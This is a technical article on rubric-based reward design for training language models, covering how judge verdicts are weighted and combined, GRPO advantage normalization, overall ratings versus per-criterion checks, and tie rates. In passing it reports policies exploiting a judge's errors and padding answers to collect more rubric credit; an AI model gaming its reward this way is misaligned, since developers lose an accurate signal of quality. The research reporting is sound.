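# Granularity and Score Aggregation in Rubric-Based Rewards

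## From a rubric to a policy update

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks for which no program can check the answer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks each response against a written list of criteria, the rubric. A formula combines the judge's results for each response into one number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with higher rewards more likely. In the standard setup, the judge's results on individual criteria affect the policy only through the reward.

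### Tasks without an automatic check

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a test can check the output. The final answer to a math problem can be compared with the known solution, and a program can be run against its tests. Medical advice and research reports have no comparable test. The Chinese lab Moonshot makes the same distinction on its page for Kimi K2 (2025), which lists math and competition coding as verifiable tasks and writing a research report as a non-verifiable one.

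For open-ended tasks, developers have often relied on reward models, which learn from human choices between pairs of responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models overfit to surface features such as response length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. Asking a judge for a single rating from 1 to 10 is easier, but a 6 doesn't show which part of the response was at fault.

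The term "rubric" comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, defining a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can decide independently of one another. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

One example comes from RaR-Medicine, a dataset of 20,166 medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues released, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. A man of 50 who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) and then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction carries risks of its own. The rubric has seven criteria, shortened here:

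| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
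| Interprets the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

An exact-match test for "150" would accept an unexplained guess of 150 and reject a careful answer of 140, while the rubric gives each partial credit. However, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics in this dataset from the reference answers, so a mistake in a reference answer can carry over into the criteria.

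Large developers use such scores too, sometimes on tasks that do have tests. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on rubric-based feedback, with the model acting as its own judge. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a training report on another large model, describes coding tasks on which most attempts pass the tests. The developers multiply the test result by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for how the model worked, so attempts can still receive different scores when all of them pass. Controlled comparisons of reward formulas mostly use much smaller open models. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

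### From verdicts to a reward

A verdict is the judge's result on one criterion, in the simplest case 1 for met and 0 for unmet. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, because a judge that scores several at once tends to let its impression of one affect the others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges in rubric-based training on medical and science questions and found that switching the judge alone substantially changed the quality of the resulting policy.

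The usual way to combine the verdicts is a normalized weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, which reflects its importance. With positive weights, dividing by their total keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with 20 criteria and one with 7. If the rubric has a single criterion and an automatic test decides it, the formula reduces to an ordinary answer check. Gunjal and colleagues call this method explicit aggregation. They also tested implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

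Negative weights need a further convention. Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the sum of the positive weights and clip the result to between 0 and 1. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses the same denominator. In the bicarbonate rubric, the positive weights add up to 22. A response that meets all six positive criteria but omits the risks of overcorrection would score 21/22, or 0.95. One that meets only the two essential criteria and omits the risks would score 9/22, or 0.41.

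Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative numbers in their own training runs by phrasing pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). They replaced the numeric weights with one value per category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. For the bicarbonate question, this raises the pitfall's influence from about 0.05 of the reward to 0.17.

Suppose a smaller rubric has four criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the policy has written four responses to one prompt. Response A meets criterion 1. Response B meets criteria 2 and 4, response C meets 1, 2 and 3, and response D meets 1 and 4. The weights add up to 10, so A earns 4/10 = 0.4, B earns (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4, C earns 0.9 and D earns 0.5.

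### From rewards to an update

The four responses form a response group, a set of responses that the policy produced for one prompt and the training algorithm compares with each other. The algorithm is commonly Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Ge, Liang and colleagues call it the de facto standard in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026).

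A reward of 0.5 is good or bad only against some expectation. An earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to supply that expectation. GRPO saves the memory and computation by using the mean reward of the group. The groups had 64 responses in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The advantage of response $i$ is its distance from the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

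$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In the example, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.206.

| Response | Criterion 1 (weight 4) | Criterion 2 (weight 3) | Criterion 3 (weight 2) | Criterion 4 (weight 1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | | | | 0.4 | −0.73 |
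| B | | met | | met | 0.4 | −0.73 |
| C | met | met | met | | 0.9 | +1.70 |
| D | met | | | met | 0.5 | −0.24 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses. Some implementations, including *MetaRubric* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than that number. The advantages are then −0.63, −0.63, +1.47 and −0.21, smaller in magnitude but in the same proportions.

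*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the update from these numbers, leaving out the division by the standard deviation and GRPO's limits on step size. Each response has a direction in which the policy's parameters could move to make that response more likely. The update multiplies each direction by the response's advantage and averages the results, so a positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, any push toward C comes with a push away from the others.

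Response D shows that a response's advantage depends on the rest of its group. D meets the most important criterion and earns half of the available credit, yet its advantage is negative because C is in the group. Without C, the rewards would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, D's advantage would be +1.41, and the update would make D more likely.

### What reaches the policy

Only reward differences within a group train the policy, so a criterion that every response meets, or every response misses, contributes nothing to the update, whatever its weight. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. Suppose the example had a fifth criterion of weight 5. If all four responses met it, the rewards would rise to 0.60, 0.60, 0.93 and 0.67. If none met it, they would fall to 0.27, 0.27, 0.60 and 0.33.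 In both cases the advantages would stay as they are in the table.

The same proof applies to dividing by the total weight. This division makes rewards comparable across prompts, but it does not change the advantages once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It does change them in variants that do not divide by the standard deviation, and when developers add another reward, such as an answer check, before they compute the advantage.

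When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update. On right-or-wrong tasks, *DAPO* (2025) avoids this by sampling extra prompts and discarding those on which the policy's answers are all right or all wrong. Rubric scores have more possible values, so equal rewards across a group are less likely but still possible. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore lists non-zero variance whenever responses differ in quality as its first requirement for a rubric reward.

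Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it erases the difference between large and small gaps in reward. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages, although a difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge's scores. With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards is always between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division scales all such groups by a similar factor. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the factor can be much larger.

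*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows how large this amplification can be in a study of recommendation lists. The reward for an item was the share of human responders who had named it, yet a hit on an item that one of 40 responders had named could earn the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 had named. In one run with a three-billion-parameter model, the divergence that measures how far the policy has drifted rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Training on another small model remained stable with a control on response length. The paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

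Ge and colleagues analyze why GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards on a prompt. They argue that the variance of those rewards bounds how sharply the training objective curves there, so the division acts as an automatic step size, with smaller steps where the curve is sharper. In their tests on math problems with 0/1 rewards, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion parameters the results with and without it were statistically indistinguishable. They did not test whether the benefit carries over to fractional rubric scores.

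Combining the criterion scores into one reward also loses information, before any normalization. Response A meets only the heaviest criterion, while response B meets two lighter ones instead. Both have a reward of 0.4 and an advantage of −0.73, so the update discourages them equally.

Every token, the word or word fragment that a model writes at each step, receives the advantage of the whole response. The update therefore makes the sentences that met criterion 2 in B less likely along with the rest of B, even though C got a third of its reward from the same criterion. *CriPO* (2026) calls this reward ambiguity and warns that it can penalize useful behavior. Some of the error should average out over many groups, though not within a single group of four, because responses that meet criterion 2 will on average score higher than those that do not.

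Rao and Callison-Burch count the scoring scale, the weights and the aggregation rule among the consequential choices in rubric design, and training adds a fourth, the normalization. Changing any of the four would change the results in the example. On a graded scale, A could earn half credit for half meeting criterion 2, which would raise its reward to 0.55 and break the tie with B. Equal weights would give B 0.5 and A 0.25. An aggregation rule that gives 1 only when a response meets every criterion would give all four responses 0, so the group would provide no training signal. GRPO normalizes the total reward, but normalizing each criterion separately before adding the results would give A and B different advantages, even with the original weights.

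## One overall score from the judge

A judge can also skip the verdicts and return one rating for the whole response, which becomes the reward without weights or a formula. The judge still has to balance the response's strengths against its faults, but it does so within a single call, and only the rating is visible.

### Three ways to ask for a rating

Gunjal and colleagues tested three such requests, each for a whole number from 1 to 10, and rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

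In a direct rating, the judge gets only the question, the response, and a scale from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). For the bicarbonate question, the judge would have to determine on its own that 780 mEq is the full requirement and not a safe first dose. It would also have to decide how many points to deduct for a missing warning about overcorrection, and whether a correct dose with a thin explanation deserves a 6 or an 8.

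When the judge rates a response against a reference answer, the reference supplies the correct dose, but the judge still has to decide which differences are errors. An answer of 140 mEq and an answer that recommends 150 mEq for a different but valid reason both differ from the reference, but only the first is wrong.

Implicit aggregation replaces the reference answer with the rubric, including category labels such as "essential" and "optional". The judge is instructed to consider all criteria together and to give a lower rating to a response that violates several. The rubric specifies what to look for, but the judge still decides on its own whether the response meets each criterion, how much more an essential criterion counts than an optional one, and which of the ten ratings to give. It outputs only the rating, so nobody can check those steps.

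A single rating also requires fewer judge calls. With 16 responses per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, separate verdicts take 120 calls per prompt and implicit aggregation takes 16. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, still use implicit aggregation and cite the saved calls as its benefit.

### What the rubric adds to a rating

Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge for their Qwen2.5-7B policy. One set of runs used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They held out 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others.

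| Training signal | Score on the held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit aggregation, rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Implicit aggregation, rubrics written by humans | 34.8% |
| Implicit aggregation, rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

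Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points over a direct rating, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference did about as well as the reference. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference or a rubric. HealthBench somewhat favors rubric training because it also scores responses against a rubric. In the paper's main comparison, gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final test, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would also have scored higher on the test.

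The gain from a rubric also depended on the judge. In a separate set of medical runs, policies trained with a seven-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with the rubric and 22.0% with direct ratings. The scores were 25.0% and 24.9% with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and 27.9% and 25.3% with gpt-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges without any training, on about 3,000 pairs of a clinician-approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy. The rubric helped judges of every size prefer the better answer, and helped the smallest most.

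The table has no row for explicit aggregation, but Gunjal and colleagues compared it with implicit aggregation in other runs. They trained on their own medical and science datasets and tested on the full HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation gave the best results. They report relative gains for their best variant over direct ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

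Gunjal and colleagues attribute the result to the weights. They argue that fixed weighted sums give the developer more control but "can be brittle", because good weights are hard to find. Their explicit runs used the same category weights for every question, while a judge that reads the whole rubric can treat the same label differently from case to case. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not show that the weights caused the result, because the two methods also differ in how many judgments go into a reward and how many values the reward can take. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice of method to the application, since a developer can inspect an explicit sum more easily.

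### Ratings against separate checks

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, found an advantage for separate checks. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on about 10,000 questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects, all with known answers. The policy wrote eight responses per question, and three kinds of reward competed:

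- an outcome reward, for which a program compared the final answer with the known one;
- a rating, for which a judge, Qwen3-32B, compared the response with a reference answer;
- a rubric reward, for which the same judge gave a pass/fail verdict on each criterion and a weighted sum combined the verdicts.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the rubrics from its own worked solutions. Some criteria covered intermediate and final results, and others covered reasoning steps. A response that got all the results right earned the full reward even if it reasoned differently.

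Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% before training, 52.3% with the outcome reward, 52.7% with the rating and 53.7% with the rubric. The smaller model started at 36.8% and reached 42.9%, 43.4% and 43.6% with the same three rewards. The rubric scored highest at both sizes, but it led the rating by only 0.2 points for the smaller model, compared with a full point for the larger one, where it was ahead on 9 of the 12 benchmarks. Bi and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which makes differences of this size harder to trust.

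The paper's explanation is that the outcome reward was too often zero to teach the model much, while the rating varied more but was noisy and depended partly on the judge's own preferences. A judge can answer a pass/fail question about one result more reliably. The ablation fits this account, because a rubric with only the criteria on results reached 53.5%, and the criteria on reasoning steps added 0.2 points. However, the judge that gave ratings saw a reference answer and no rubric, so the experiment favors a rubric with separate checks over a rating against a reference, but doesn't show how implicit aggregation would have done on the same questions.

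### Why an overall score can be unstable

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies planning one trip for several travelers whose wishes conflict, a task on which overall scores are especially unreliable. A plan's score depends on how well it serves each traveler and on how much each traveler counts, and a judge that gives one score has to assess both at once.

Let $u_j$ be how well the plan really serves traveler $j$, and let $w_j$ be the weight that traveler should have, with all weights adding up to 1. The correct reward is the sum of $w_j u_j$. Zheng and colleagues model the judge's score as

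$$\hat r = \sum_j (w_j + \eta_j)(u_j + \delta_j) + \epsilon$$

where $\delta_j$ is the judge's error in estimating how well the plan serves traveler $j$, $\eta_j$ is the drift in that traveler's implicit weight, and $\epsilon$ is whatever noise remains. The drifts add up to zero, because extra weight for one traveler has to come from the others. If the three kinds of error average zero and are independent of each other, and the estimation errors are also independent between travelers, the variance of the score is

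$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \underbrace{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_{\delta_j}^2}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j \eta_j u_j\Big)}_{\text{weight drift}} + \underbrace{\sigma_\epsilon^2}_{\text{residual noise}} + \sum_j \sigma_{\eta_j}^2 \sigma_{\delta_j}^2$$

The last sum is an interaction between the first two kinds of error, and it is small when both are small.

More careful checking of each traveler's needs reduces the estimation term but does nothing about weight drift as long as the judge still chooses the weights. Drift does no harm when the plan serves everyone equally well, since moving weight between equal numbers leaves the sum unchanged. If all $n$ weights drift by similar amounts, with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, the drift term becomes

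$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_j(u_j)$$

so it grows with the spread between well-served and badly served travelers.

In one of their measured cases, a plan for five travelers received satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. Across many rewordings of the same plan, the judge's weights averaged about 0.13, 0.14, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.26, which would give a total of roughly 4.4. For one rewording, the judge used weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and the total dropped to 3.7.

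To measure such shifts, Zheng and colleagues wrote 60 plans and produced 55 versions of each that changed the wording, order or formatting but not the content. Among medium- and high-quality plans for eight travelers, these changes caused about 2.6 times as much score variance as scoring an identical text repeatedly. In one test, the score from a judge that always gives the same input the same score rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when the plan's three travelers appeared in a different order.

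Weight drift accounted for only 2% to 7% of the total variance, so most of the instability had other causes. With eight travelers, drift typically moved a single score by 14% of the standard deviation among rewordings, but in one case out of twenty it moved the score by 38% or more. The researchers could see the weights only by asking the judge to write them down, and the weights behind a single unexplained rating may drift more or less than the written ones.

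The formula also applies to a rubric, with criteria in place of travelers. Suppose a response meets four of eight equally weighted criteria, and the weights vary by about a tenth of their size, as they did for eight travelers. This drift adds a standard deviation of about 0.02 to a reward between 0 and 1. Each criterion is worth 0.125, so the drift would rarely reverse the order of two responses that differ by a whole criterion. It has no effect on a response that meets every criterion or none.

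### From unstable scores to wrong advantages

An error that raises every score in a response group equally cancels out in GRPO. If the judge applied the same odd weights to all 16 responses, the ranking would be stable, though not the one the developer intended. Errors that differ from response to response do reach the advantage. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often the advantage then still has the right sign. For a response whose true reward lies a distance $d$ from the group mean, in a group of $G$ responses with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$, the probability is

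$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a group of eight in which the judge's errors vary as much as the true rewards do. A response one standard deviation from the mean gets the right sign 86% of the time, and one half that far away gets it 70% of the time. If the variance of the errors is twice as large, the 86% falls to 78%.

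Zheng and colleagues point out that these are best-case figures, because real judges also make systematic errors, such as favoring longer texts. Averaging several ratings of the same response reduces random error, but the average still reflects the judge's habitual weights, which no developer chose.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give a second theoretical argument for separate judgments, which they call criterion dilution. Their judge picks the better of two responses. When it is asked about one criterion, its choice depends on the gap between the responses on that criterion. When it is asked about the whole rubric, it in effect multiplies this gap by the criterion's implicit weight $\alpha$ and adds the gaps on all other criteria, which can hide or outweigh it. In their model, one choice then carries roughly $\alpha^2$ times as much information about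 the criterion, as long as neither outcome is close to certain. With eight equally weighted criteria, that is 1/64 as much.

That number overstates how much ordinary GRPO loses with one overall score, because GRPO adds up the criterion scores before the policy learns from them. Judging the criteria separately still has a smaller benefit. If the gaps are small and the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the average of eight separate comparisons has the same expected signal as one overall comparison and about an eighth of the noise variance.

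### Where each method has the better case

Both arguments take the weighted sum of the criteria as the correct target. In practice a rubric leaves things out, and an explicit sum keeps rewarding a response for each further criterion it covers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, contains the clearest test of this. Its policy is several times larger than those of Gunjal and colleagues. The developers trained it for 200 steps with each kind of aggregation and evaluated it on two harder versions of HealthBench, with and without a correction for answer length.

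| | Explicit aggregation | Implicit aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation gets higher plain scores but clearly lower ones once length is taken into account, because its answers grew to about twice the length of the others. The developers suggest that a judge giving one overall score stops raising it when meeting further criteria no longer affects its overall assessment, so the policy gains less by adding material. They chose implicit aggregation for this stage of training. The report notes that most of its configurations were trained only once, but the 28-point gap on HealthBench Hard is large. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*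 (2026) reports a similar result at eight billion parameters, where implicit aggregation scored 47.6 and a weighted sum scored 29.5.

Implicit aggregation is easier to justify when the rubric covers only part of what makes a response good, when the criteria are easy to satisfy by writing more, or when nobody can say in advance how much each criterion should count. Separate verdicts are a better fit when each criterion has a definite answer and the rubric covers most of what matters, as with the intermediate results that Bi and colleagues checked. They also suit developers who need to see why a response earned its reward.

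It is harder to say whether one overall score suits tasks where people's interests conflict. Zheng and colleagues trained a policy with about 30 billion parameters on four rewards for the travel task and measured how well the plans served the group. The untrained policy scored 6.17. A pass/fail checklist raised this to 6.28, a five-part rubric with fixed weights to 6.31, and a direct rating to 6.50. The checklist had also been the least stable method on plans for eight travelers, with a variance of 2.22 against 1.57 for direct ratings. The researchers attribute this to pass/fail answers that flip when the wording changes. All three of these rewards made the plans less fair than the untrained policy's.

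The best reward, at 7.07, scored each traveler's satisfaction separately and combined the scores using weights. The researchers had set these weights from the travelers' requirements before the judge saw any plan. This reward was also the only one that improved fairness. Part of its advantage may come from using tools and programs, instead of the judge, to check facts and constraints.

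## Score resolution and tied rewards

An overall rating from 1 to 10 gives the reward ten possible values, however long the rubric is. For a sum of separate verdicts, the number of possible values depends on the number of criteria, their weights and the scale of each verdict. A coarse reward often gives two responses of different quality the same score, and GRPO then treats them as equal. A finer reward separates more responses, but some of the differences are only noise in the judge's scores.

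### How many rewards a scale allows

With $K$ equally weighted pass/fail criteria, the reward depends only on the number of criteria met, so it has $K+1$ possible values. Four criteria allow 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the judge instead gives each criterion a whole-number score from 0 to 10, the reward has $10K+1$ possible values, which is 41 for four criteria.

Suppose two responses each meet every criterion with probability one half, independently of everything else. They tie if both meet the same number of criteria, which happens with probability

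$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\binom{K}{k}\frac{1}{2^K}\right]^2 = \binom{2K}{K}\frac{1}{4^K}$$

The probability of a tie is 0.50 for one criterion, 0.27 for four and 0.21 for seven. It falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of criteria, so halving it takes about four times as many criteria. Unequal weights reduce ties without adding criteria. Giving four criteria the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 allows eleven different totals instead of five and lowers the probability of a tie from 0.27 to 0.10.

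Real responses tie more often than this. A policy that meets each of four equally weighted criteria 90% of the time produces ties in 52% of pairs, because most of its responses score 1 or 0.75. Differences in difficulty between criteria also produce ties. If the policy always meets two of the four criteria and never meets the other two, all its responses score 0.5.

### Tie rate and uniform groups

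Two statistics describe how much a reward distinguishes between responses in a group. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The share of uniform groups is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the example of a group of eight in which six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, so the tie rate is 53.6%, but the group is not uniform.

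That group still trains the policy. The six tied responses each get an advantage of +0.47, the seventh gets −0.28 and the last −2.56. The update mostly discourages the response that scored 0 and reinforces the six tied responses equally, even if one of them is much better than the others.

In a uniform group, where every response gets the same reward, the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual implementation and sets all the advantages to zero, so the group gives no training signal. The developer still pays to generate the responses and to judge them, which takes 60 judge calls with eight responses and 7.5 criteria per rubric. The paper also defines the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, which is one minus the share of uniform groups.

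If responses were independent, groups in which every response gets the same score would be rare. With four equally weighted criteria, each passed with probability one half, about one group of eight in 2,400 would be uniform. Zhang and colleagues found that 2.6% to 8.4% of groups were uniform in early training with separate pass/fail verdicts, even though their rubrics had more criteria and unequal weights. This suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to meet and miss the same criteria.

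### Pass/fail or 0 to 10 for each criterion

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer-grained verdicts produce a better policy. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on the medical and science datasets released by Gunjal and colleagues, with eight responses per prompt. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B, a weak model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. It scored each criterion in a separate call, either as met or unmet, or on a scale from 0 to 10, where 1 to 9 meant partial satisfaction. A weighted sum combined the verdicts with both scoring formats.

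A third and larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained policies, so a policy could not gain just by exploiting the errors of its own training judge. The medical policies answered HealthBench questions and 500 held-out questions from the medical dataset. The science policies answered ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, and 500 held-out science questions. Each cell gives two scores in percent, the first after training with pass/fail verdicts and the second after training with 0–10 verdicts.

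| Policy and training judge | HealthBench | Held-out medicine | ResearchQA | Held-out science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0 / 13.9 | 26.6 / 25.5 | 37.1 / 40.0 | 30.2 / 33.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 / 25.2 | 31.3 / 31.5 | 55.8 / 55.5 | 51.6 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B | 15.8 / 16.4 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1 / 26.9 | 32.1 / 32.6 | 55.7 / 58.9 | 52.2 / 52.0 |

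The 0–10 verdicts led in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, since 16 coin flips would give ten or more heads 23% of the time. The split by judge is more informative. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0–10 verdicts led in seven of eight comparisons, and their average lead over all eight was 1.1 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, they led in three of eight. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a further check that used a seven-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge, the 0–10 verdicts led on three of four tests, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and trailed by 1.0 on the fourth.

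As expected, scoring from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and lowered the share of uniform groups in seven of them.

However, the finer verdicts were not consistently more accurate. Three stronger models judged responses collected from training, and their majority vote served as the reference for pass/fail verdicts and their mean score as the reference for ratings. In all four of its settings, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference less often when it gave ratings than when it gave pass/fail verdicts. Qwen2.5-3B agreed more often with ratings in three of its four settings, but it became worse at withholding credit where none was due. In seven of the eight settings, the judge's written explanation also supported a rating less reliably than a pass/fail verdict.

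Ratings looked steadier than pass/fail verdicts when the judge scored the same response repeatedly, partly because of how agreement is measured. A change from 7 to 6 counts as 90% agreement, while a flipped pass/fail verdict counts as 0%.

The stronger judge became less accurate but still trained better policies in most comparisons. The most likely reason is that GRPO needs score differences between responses. If one response covers half of a criterion and another ignores it, a judge that marks both as unmet may be correct under a strict reading, but the tied scores don't favor the first response. Ratings of 4 and 0 would preserve the order, even if the reference scores were 6 and 1. Strict thresholds lose more of these differences.

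Another possible explanation is the order of the judge's output. The pass/fail prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, while the printed prompt for ratings lists the score before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested this order separately with pass/fail verdicts and found that giving the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that explaining first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. Compared with pass/fail verdicts given before the explanation, the 0–10 scores lead in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but lose all eight with Qwen2.5-3B. The benefit of a finer scale therefore seems to depend on whether the judge can use it.

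### All criteria in one call

Judging each criterion separately takes one call per criterion, so developers sometimes send the judge the whole rubric and ask for a list of pass/fail verdicts. This takes one call per response, as an overall rating does. The reward formula and the number of values the reward can take stay the same.

Even so, batching the criteria raised the tie rate in seven of the eight settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the share of uniform groups in all eight. Most of the increase came from the weak judge on science prompts:

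| Policy and judge, science prompts | Tie rate, separate calls | Tie rate, one call | Uniform groups, separate calls | Uniform groups, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 26.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B | 32.8% | 32.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B | 28.9% | 35.9% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

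On medical prompts, the tie rate rose by only one to three and a half points with either judge. Uniform groups explain only part of the increase in the first row, because the tie rate among the other groups still rose from about 29% to 42%.

When given the whole list, the weak judge marked more criteria as met at every position in the rubric, and the increase was larger at the beginning and in the middle than near the end. If a judge approves nearly everything, good and bad responses get the same high reward. Batching also lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings.

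The trained policies were harmed less than one would expect from these numbers. Batching scored higher in 6 of the 16 test-score comparisons. For the Qwen3-1.7B policy in the second row, a third of the groups gave no signal, and its scores fell from 55.8% to 54.7% on ResearchQA and from 51.6% to 49.4% on the held-out science questions. With the seven-billion-parameter model, each method scored higher on two of the four tests.

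In another setting, a similar rise in ties did not visibly hurt the policy. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without explanations, the tie rate for Qwen3-1.7B on medical prompts rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of uniform groups rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. Yet the policy's scores barely changed, going from 26.1% to 26.2% on HealthBench and from 32.1% to 32.3% on the held-out questions. The tie statistics cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, so the gap in ties may have narrowed later. Still, the tie rate on its own is a poor predictor of how good the policy becomes. Uniform groups waste computation, but the remaining groups can still improve the policy.

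### Small gaps become large advantages

A finer scale has the opposite risk, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify a small difference in scores. Suppose seven responses in a group score 0.8 and one scores 0.7. The mean is 0.7875 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the lowest response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. If the lowest response had scored 0, the standard deviation would have been 0.265 and the advantages would have been the same. Without the division, the advantages would be eight times larger in the second case.

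*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the study of recommendation lists, states this as a proposition for groups of eight. With 0/1 rewards, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51 across groups whose rewards are not all equal. If rewards lie on a grid with steps of size $\delta$, a group's standard deviation is proportional to $\delta$ when one response is a single step above the rest. Dividing by it magnifies the gap up to $1/\delta$ times as much as in a group with one full hit among misses.

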